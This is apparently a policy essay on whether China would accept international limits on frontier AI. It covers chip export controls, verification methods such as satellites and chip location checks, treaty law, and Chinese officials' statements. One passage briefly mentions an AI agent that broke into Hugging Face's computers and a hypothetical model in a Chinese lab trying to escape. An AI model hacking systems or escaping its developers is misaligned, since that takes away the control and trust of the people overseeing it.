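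Chinese companies have commercial reasons both to publish their models and to withhold them. They have few chips for serving foreign customers, and publishing lets those customers run the models on their own hardware. If this is part of why they publish, chip controls may be encouraging the spread of open models. But a company earns less from a model that competitors can offer more cheaply, and Anthropic notes that investors in China's AI companies are worried about revenue. Companies that can't earn enough from open models may stop publishing their best ones even if Beijing doesn't order them to.

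China's agreement could limit future open models, because Beijing can order its companies to test a model before publishing it or to withhold the weights above some level of ability. It would not bring back models that people have already downloaded. Other governments could check such a rule more easily than most AI limits because publication is public, so China would have to accept the limit but not inspections of its data centres. Withholding a model's weights would keep it from criminals and other countries, but the Chinese company and its government would still have it.

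Such a rule would have to cover other countries as well. OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral have also published open-weight models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Beijing would have little reason to accept a limit on publication that Washington doesn't impose on its own companies.

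## What can outsiders not do inside China without its agreement?

Critics of chip denial often say that a limit China never accepted would be illegitimate and that nobody could enforce it there. These objections are separate, because an unfair rule can still work, and a rule that everyone thinks is fair can fail if nobody can check compliance. "Illegitimate" can mean that the countries that made the rule had no legal authority over China, that the rule is unfair, or that the people who would have to obey it don't accept it.

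### Legal authority

The critics are right about legal authority, though this helps them less than they might hope. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that isn't a party to it unless that state consents. The commentary *Article 34* bases this rule on the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that the rule isn't absolute. The main exception is custom. A rule that begins in a treaty can bind outsiders once states generally follow it as law. But custom usually takes a long time to form, and a state that keeps objecting can normally stay outside it.

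If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea signed a treaty that capped training runs, China would therefore break no obligation by training a larger model. But Article 34 doesn't oblige the members to sell China chips. An export ban binds the seller, whose own government has the authority to impose it. China challenged the first American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the United States maintains that the organisation can't review decisions about national security.

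The line is less clear when a rule applies in other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered in China's trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, because a data centre in Malaysia now needs an American licence to serve certain customers. But the Malaysian company is the one that must get the licence, so Malaysia's objection would matter more than China's.

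The law also affects how a coalition may obtain China's signature. Under Article 52 of the Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted economic pressure to count too, but the conference that adopted the Convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. An agreement that China signed to get chips would therefore probably be valid, but one it signed because another state had threatened to bomb its data centres might well be void.

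### Can unequal rules gain acceptance?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known unequal treaty still in force. It allows five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. China stayed out for more than 20 years and criticised the treaty as discriminatory, but joined in 1992.

China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent than it looks for persuading China to accept a rule it dislikes, because the terms favoured China. The treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. It could therefore keep its arsenal and didn't have to admit inspectors to its weapons sites. It mainly gave up the freedom to help other countries get the bomb.

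The countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars from having nuclear weapons are a better test of an unequal rule. More than 180 have accepted the ban, along with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build weapons. Many complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to pursue disarmament, but nearly all have stayed in. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb. The rule has worked well with countries that had little need of nuclear weapons or had an ally to protect them, and badly with some of those that wanted the weapons most.

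China wants advanced AI and already makes some of the best models, so a treaty that put it on the restricted side would face the same problem the Non-Proliferation Treaty had with India. A coalition could instead offer China equal standing, as MIRI's draft agreement does. Chip controls could then give China a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using the allies' export controls this way, to encourage countries to take part in an international agency that would inspect data centres. The controls would then help to obtain China's consent rather than replace it.

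Fairness affects compliance mainly by changing how hard a government tries to get around a rule. Beijing has responded to the current one-sided controls by pushing its companies towards domestic chips, and after the November rule its Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A cap that also bound American developers would be easier to defend, although China might still object that others had written it.

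Companies such as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia must obey an export ban, and their own governments can punish them if they don't, so the ban can work even if everyone in China rejects it. A limit on training inside China depends on Chinese officials, lab managers and data-centre operators obeying it. Beijing could compel Chinese companies to comply even if they disliked the rule, but no foreign government could.

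### What can outsiders check?

Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of checking an AI agreement in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They grouped them into methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its approval, and methods that rely on rules about hardware. The table sorts the main methods by whose cooperation they would need in China.

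| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Nobody's |
| Supply records | How many chips each buyer received | Chipmakers and their governments, including China's for chips made there |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is near its declared site | The chip's maker and its operator |
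| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | The utility, which in China belongs to the state |
| On-site inspection | What the chips are computing | China's government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | False declarations and secret projects | The staff, and a government that lets them speak safely |

Satellites are the most useful way to monitor data centres without China's permission. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think governments could use them for this within a year. Infrared images can show that a data centre is in use, because its chips run constantly and its temperature may barely change during the day. But satellite images, including infrared ones, probably can't show whether a data centre is running AI or something else.

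Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public claims with visible activity at a site in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It finds inconsistencies and concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines and permits alone.

Supply records are better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, though it leaves out smaller sites by design. Diversion also makes the records less reliable. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that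 Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

The most direct records of chips made in Chinese factories are in China. Outsiders can estimate SMIC's output from its tools and purchases, but existing estimates of how many advanced wafers it makes differ by about a factor of three.

Intelligence agencies can go further than public researchers by intercepting messages or recruiting sources. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that states may be able to do this without the other side's help, but that its effectiveness is unclear and third parties would find the results hard to verify. That is a serious problem for a coalition, because the United States might be sure that China had broken a limit and still be unable to convince the Netherlands or Japan without exposing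 its sources.

### How large could a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts. The threshold is based on a single public study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

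If a government tried to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They calculate that about a million chips worldwide would probably remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Most of those chips are probably spread among many owners.

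The next table shows what sites of different sizes could do at 40% utilisation. MIRI proposes capping training at 10^24 FLOP, and Anthony Aguirre proposes 10^27 FLOP.

| Size in H100s | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Often not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very probably | 7 hours | 289 days |

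A site far too small for satellites to find reliably could break MIRI's cap within a month. To break Aguirre's cap within a year, a government would have to hide a site at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible. Satellites and supply records may therefore be enough to detect violations of a high cap, but they aren't enough for a low one.

### Checks built into chips

If outsiders can't enter a data centre, the chips inside it might report on themselves. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which answers with proof of its identity. The server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

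100,000 km × round-trip time in seconds.

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested, and a missing reply doesn't show where the chip has gone. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering with this check.

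An industry association that includes Nvidia called the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act potentially unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips.

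China had objected to such checks long before. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company. According to TRT World, the regulator claimed that American experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, and it told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks". It also mentioned that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

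A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, and this one doesn't settle whether the H20 had such a function. But Beijing doesn't have to prove that it did to make a location check useless inside China. It can tell companies not to buy chips that include one, or not to install the software. Nvidia designed its tool as software that customers choose to install, and a company that owns smuggled chips has good reason not to install it. The check there could therefore cover only chips whose owners were willing to report them.

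The same check is more useful in Malaysia or Singapore, where a cloud company that refuses it could lose access to Nvidia's next chips. The check supports chip denial because it can help show that chips have left a data centre, but it can't show what chips in China are computing.

Foster wants to go further and require each advanced chip to confirm that it has a licence before it can connect. This would give the United States some control over smuggled chips, but none over Chinese-made ones. It would also make possible the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator fears, giving Beijing a much better reason to keep such chips out.

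The dispute doesn't show that China would refuse every technical check. American lawmakers had proposed this one without China, and an American company would have run it. Baker and colleagues treat distrust of the supplier as a severe problem for checks built into chips, and American officials relying on a Huawei chip would have the same problem. Baker and colleagues also consider separate monitoring devices that both sides would examine before anyone attached them to the chips. China wouldn't have to trust Nvidia to accept those devices, but it would still have to agree to them.

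### Inspectors, staff and incident reports

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how much access a strict limit could require. Members of the agreement would accept continuous on-site verification of how declared data centres use their chips. If inspectors couldn't be sure that the chips were doing nothing forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off, and someone would have to keep checking that they stayed off. The draft points out that American meat producers can't slaughter animals without government inspectors present. This shows constant inspection of a private business is practical, but those inspectors work for the producers' own government.

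China already accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to all its members. AI inspections might expose more valuable secrets, including the trained parameters of a company's best model, so this precedent is encouraging but limited.

Even if China consented, inspection wouldn't be ready immediately. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, describe six layers of verification. Two use monitoring devices outside the chips, one uses features inside them, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only intelligence might work without the host country's cooperation. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification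 for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful and think states could verify rules about data centres within a few years.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres, but outsiders would find only 30% of undeclared ones. A government that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared site and have about a 30% chance of being caught. Access to declared sites is therefore of limited value without some way to search for undeclared ones.

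The Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other distant methods because missiles are large enough to count from above. An AI agreement could take the same approach by limiting the number of very large data centres. Outsiders could then check China's compliance but not enforce it.

Only the Chinese state can enforce limits on AI inside China. It can license a data centre, order a lab to stop a training run, or prosecute a manager who lies about one. Foreign governments can sanction a company or refuse it chips, but these measures only discourage it from disobeying. A company that already has enough chips can finish its training run before they have much effect.

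Reports of accidents depend on Beijing too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks the new incident channel between the two governments will need laws in both countries requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Outsiders may notice an AI agent that breaks into their computers, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. They are much less likely to learn that a model in a Chinese lab tried to escape and failed, though that may be just as useful a warning.

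### Does chip denial need inspectors?

Supporters of chip denial can reply that if China has too few chips to break a limit, nobody needs to find out how it uses them. This is true only if even the highest credible number of chips in China would be too few to reach the forbidden level, because outsiders can't rule that number out without inspections.

ChinaTalk's figures from November 2026 imply that China had about 4.8 million H100-equivalents inside its borders. If they all worked on one training run for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is below a cap of 10^29. But the estimate is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's April count, the upper ends of the ranges for chips inside China add up to about 1.6 times the median. If the November figure is too low by the same factor, China had almost eight million, which could just about reach the cap in a year.

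A cap of 10^29 FLOP would probably hold for a year or more without inspectors, because no government is likely to use all its chips for one training run. A sixth of the 4.8 million chips could break a cap of 10^28 FLOP within a year, and a sixtieth could break a cap of 10^27. To enforce either of these lower caps, outsiders would need to know what the chips were doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the reply some support. They think controlling the supply of new chips will remain easier than finding hidden ones, because so few companies make the necessary parts and machines. But their plan also halts production at any factory that outsiders can't track. An embargo on tools can limit the growth of SMIC's factories, which aren't hidden, but a foreign government can't send someone to count the chips or close the production line. The analysis explicitly leaves out sovereignty and how the United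 States and China would check on each other.

| Limit | Could chip denial enforce it in China without inspections? |
|---|---|
| A very high cap on training | Yes, until China has enough chips to break it |
| Slower growth in computing power | Partly, because Chinese factories keep producing |
| A low cap or a complete halt | No, because China already has enough chips |
| A ban on some uses, such as autonomous agents | No, because running a model takes few chips |
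| Safety tests or incident reports | No, because China's government has to require them |

Denying China chips also makes its stock harder to estimate. Outsiders know roughly how many chips China bought legally, but their estimates of smuggled chips vary far more. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, even under licence, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. China will probably get fewer chips as a result, but a larger share will come from smugglers and its own factories, and those are the chips foreign governments have the most trouble counting.

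## What has the Chinese government said about limits on AI?

Withholding chips from China can't enforce a low cap on training there or a requirement to test models, so those limits depend on what China's government would accept. Chinese officials often say that humans must keep control of AI and that countries shouldn't block one another's access to technology. They have said very little about the limits that Amodei, Aguirre or MIRI propose.

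How much a statement tells us depends on who made it. Xi Jinping, as party leader and president, sets the policy that other officials follow. Ministers and ministry spokespeople speak for the government, often in reply to a particular event. State newspapers such as Global Times, which belongs to the party's People's Daily, can be much harsher than the ministries, but their editorials don't commit the government to anything. Researchers at state institutes and universities don't commit it to anything either, though officials may ask some of them for advice.

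### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The most authoritative text is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In the official English version, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control". He also urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

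Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, that Xi had never been known to mention loss of control over AI specifically before this. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general. She thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems that misbehave.

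"Control" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy than in most Western writing on AI safety. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way safety researchers abroad do. Xi and Amodei may therefore have partly different dangers in mind when they both call for control of AI.

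Xi took it as given that AI is advancing quickly, and concluded that safeguards must improve. He didn't suggest slowing down. He compared AI to a fine horse and wanted it to gallop "with both speed and stability". The commitments he announced would spread the technology further. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. China could do all this and still limit its most powerful models, but Xi gave no sign of planning to.

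In the same paragraph where he discussed human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about American export controls. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused it of stretching national security and misusing export controls, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Guo added that the policy deprived developing countries, including China, of their right to technological progress.

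### Equal rights and the United Nations

Much of this goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In it, China supported keeping AI under human control and said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. It also backed talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

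In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its opening describes AI as a possible international public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, according to an unofficial translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, another unofficial translation, includes a call to help poorer countries develop their own AI and to build data centres and computing power faster around the world. Building computing power faster conflicts with some proposed limits, such as a treaty to stop its growth.

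China's principle that countries have an equal right to develop AI conflicts with some limits much more than others. A cap on the size of training runs can apply equally to every country, even if few have enough chips to reach it. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would be far less equal, because Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share imply that it would leave the United States with roughly seven times as much computing power as China. China could therefore reject the freeze and accept the cap without contradicting its principles.

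China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is more technical. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025. Like the first version from 2024, it treats AI escaping human control as a risk to manage. Because the framework is guidance, it is better evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about than of what they would forbid.

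China also wants a say in who writes the rules. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. He announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said in June that everyone was welcome to join. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls the organisation a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI technology. She doubts that it will gain much influence unless a broader range of countries joins.

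The Foreign Ministry doesn't insist that every AI limit wait for consensus at the United Nations, which might take many years. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked Guo whether a new AI dialogue with the United States marked a change in China's position. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes his answer that the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue. Going by this answer, the two governments could discuss a limit between themselves first.

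Wang came closer to an offer on 23 October, when he said China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He didn't say what the rules should restrict. On 13 November, he again asked for more dialogue on AI and objected to treating too many issues as security matters, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. Another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, has urged countries not to form closed blocs or set up ideological barriers in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies closely resembles the kind of bloc she opposed.

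### The reply of 14 September 2026

Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported his call to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry had to respond on Monday, so its answer is the best evidence we have of Beijing's view of a slowdown.

Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

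Guo didn't say that China would refuse to slow down, though the remarks are easily read that way. Amodei had made two claims, that frontier AI was advancing too fast to be safe and that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. "Fear-mongering" could refer to either. "Confrontation" fits the second better, since Amodei also wanted to deny China chips. "Vicious competition" could be a criticism of the race that he wanted to slow. Open and inclusive development is hard to combine with an embargo, but it could be fast or slow.

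Guo did not agree to a slowdown either. He did not say that China would slow down if American companies did, or that it would discuss a common limit if Washington lifted its export controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, which probably gave the ministry a reason to avoid both a promise and a refusal. Guo's reply is evidence that Beijing disliked the terms of Amodei's proposed slowdown, but only weak evidence about whether it would accept one on other terms.

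The Commerce Ministry may have gone further and called the essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, the ministry responded to the American advisory on distillation by accusing Washington of seeking an AI monopoly. Stan may have mistaken a comment on the advisory for one on the essay, so the remark is weak evidence of the ministry's view of a slowdown.

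### The security minister's warning

On 13 September, the day before Guo's reply, an official magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on the dangers of AI. The article didn't mention the American calls to slow down, and The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. The Business Times called Chen's article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses these dangers.

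Chen was most worried about politics. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society, which could "directly threaten China's political security". He also warned that AI was getting better at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them, and that foreign spies could use it to collect state secrets. According to Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the ministry also warned that people could use AI to create weapons.

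Chen wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) links this to the difficulty of regulating a technology that is developing faster than the law. His article shows that concern about AI extends well beyond the diplomats, and that Beijing has selfish reasons to want some limits. A government that fears bots and automated hacking would benefit if other countries restricted them too.

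But these dangers aren't an obvious reason to cap training. China can deal with bots at home by regulating platforms and AI services, as it already does. A security ministry might well prefer to counter foreign hackers with stronger Chinese AI than to accept a limit that applies to both sides. Chen also listed foreign technology controls among the dangers, and expected countries ahead in AI to use national security as a reason to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. The minister therefore counts chip denial among the risks of AI, although Amodei sees it as part of the protection against them.

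### State media and scholars

Global Times was much blunter than the Foreign Ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It objected mainly that Amodei would first choke off China's AI development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). The editorial listed three means of doing this: bans on selling chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter protection of American model weights.

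This is a fair account of what Amodei proposed, though he would say that the purpose of the lead is to make the slowdown safe. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. That might be true if exclusion meant labs stopped sharing what they learn about safety. In its wording, the editorial treats China's exclusion as the danger and doesn't consider how fast anyone, including Chinese companies, should develop AI.

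Global Times also asked Chinese researchers for their views. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, who comments on the technology industry, found it inconsistent to seek both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. People's Daily republished the report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which gave it a wider audience but didn't make it policy. Two days later, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. If every American position counts as containment, we can't infer from the charge which American offer Beijing would prefer.

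Some of China's leading computer scientists go much further than the government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This limit is specific and resembles the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei suggests.

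The group met again in London in April 2026 and signed a statement asking governments to work together against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological harm. They warned that within a year, people with limited skills and no state backing might be able to use some hacking methods now limited to governments, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A state university publicised the statement on its website, so the subject is evidently not taboo in China. But these scientists weren't speaking for the government, and it has no obligation to adopt their proposals.

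### Which limits have officials accepted?

The table covers only what Xi, ministers and ministries have said, leaving out the newspapers and scholars.

| Limit | Position of Chinese officials | Highest-ranking speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | Endorsed as an aim, with no test for a violation | Xi |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Endorsed in general terms | Xi |
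| Common rules and standards for all countries | Willing to discuss them, content unspecified | Xi and Wang Yi |
| Slower development of frontier AI | Criticised the American proposal, without accepting or rejecting a slowdown itself | Foreign Ministry |
| A cap on training, or a halt | Not addressed | None |
| Foreign inspection of Chinese data centres | Not addressed | None |
| Denying chips and tools to some countries | Rejected | Xi in general terms, ministries by name |
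| Rules written by a closed group of countries | Rejected | Xi in general terms, ministries by name |

Most of the aims that Chinese officials endorse are ones almost any government could share. Their objections are more specific and target particular export rules, but they don't say how large a training run should be or which abilities an AI system must never have. On the scale of consent used earlier, their statements reach only the levels of talks and shared aims. The statements include no limit precise enough for others to tell whether China is keeping to it.

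The Chinese government's silence on caps and inspections is weak evidence that it would reject them. A government that expects to negotiate has good reason not to reveal in advance what it would accept, and the American government hasn't proposed such a cap either.

### Open to equal limits, or mainly against chip controls?

One reading is that China would accept limits if they applied equally to everyone and China helped write them. Xi had attacked export controls for years without talking about loss of control, so he didn't need to raise it to attack them again. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other topics. Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai, and had discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Chen was writing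 in a magazine run by China's internet regulator, where an appeal to foreign opinion would have had little purpose.

On the other reading, Beijing talks about safety mainly to make chip controls look irresponsible. Xi raised human control and opposed "overstretching" security in the same paragraph. The Foreign Ministry answers American proposals by asking for openness, which in practice would mean more chips for China. Lu suggests that China's leaders also gain from sounding as worried as their foreign audience, because they want to sell Chinese models abroad and be taken seriously in AI governance now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether action will follow.

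These readings are compatible, because a government can fear AI and still resent an embargo. Chen's article is good evidence of real fear, but mostly of bots, hackers and spies. There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders fear their own most advanced models enough to hold them back. Lu says that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses. Strict rules on the largest Chinese training runs would be a more convincing sign of such fear than another speech, since they would burden Chinese companies and do nothing to get the chip controls lifted. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish, which would be a step in that direction.

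An American offer would also help show which reading is right, but only if it addressed the export controls on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. If the United States proposed an equal cap on training but kept its export controls, China could refuse because it didn't want a cap or because it didn't consider the terms equal, and outsiders couldn't tell which. If the United States offered to lift the controls as part of the deal and China still refused, it would be much harder to believe that Beijing had only been waiting for equal terms.

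## What has China signed or agreed to?

Since 2023 China has signed several international declarations on AI and declined to sign others. The ones it signed don't cap training, ban any kind of model or require inspections. The closest it has come to accepting a limit is a 2024 understanding with the United States that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 American officials announced a broader military pledge, but the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention it.

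### Four AI summits

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government lists China and the United States among the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. These countries warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, but they promised nothing about which models they would allow. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which didn't include China, agreed that states should have a role in testing models before release.

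Chinese delegates attended the ministers' session at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China isn't among the 27 countries that issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement with the European Union. The statement went somewhat further than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories intended to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples of severe risks included a model helping people make chemical or biological weapons and a model evading human oversight. They didn't set any thresholds in Seoul.

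The firmest promise in Seoul came from the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Zhipu therefore accepted something closer to a limit than the Chinese government did, although nobody can enforce the promise.

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative, a much higher-ranking official than it had sent to Bletchley. China and about 60 other countries signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement was mostly about access, openness and energy use, with less on catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration.

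China, the United States and more than 80 other countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects that countries could join.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have held a separate series of summits on military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among about 60 countries that endorsed a "call to action" on responsible use. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, told the meeting that countries shouldn't use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

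China attended the second military summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse its "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint was more specific than the call to action and included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China is unlikely to have objected to that passage, since Xi accepted much the same principle with Biden two months later. China may have disliked other parts of the text, or the way a small group of countries had drafted it.

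At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, according to Reuters. Neither China nor the United States did.

### Resolutions at the United Nations

China has supported the UN's general resolutions on AI. In March 2024 it co-sponsored a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Its resolutions don't bind members, and neither of these calls on any country to hold back a model.

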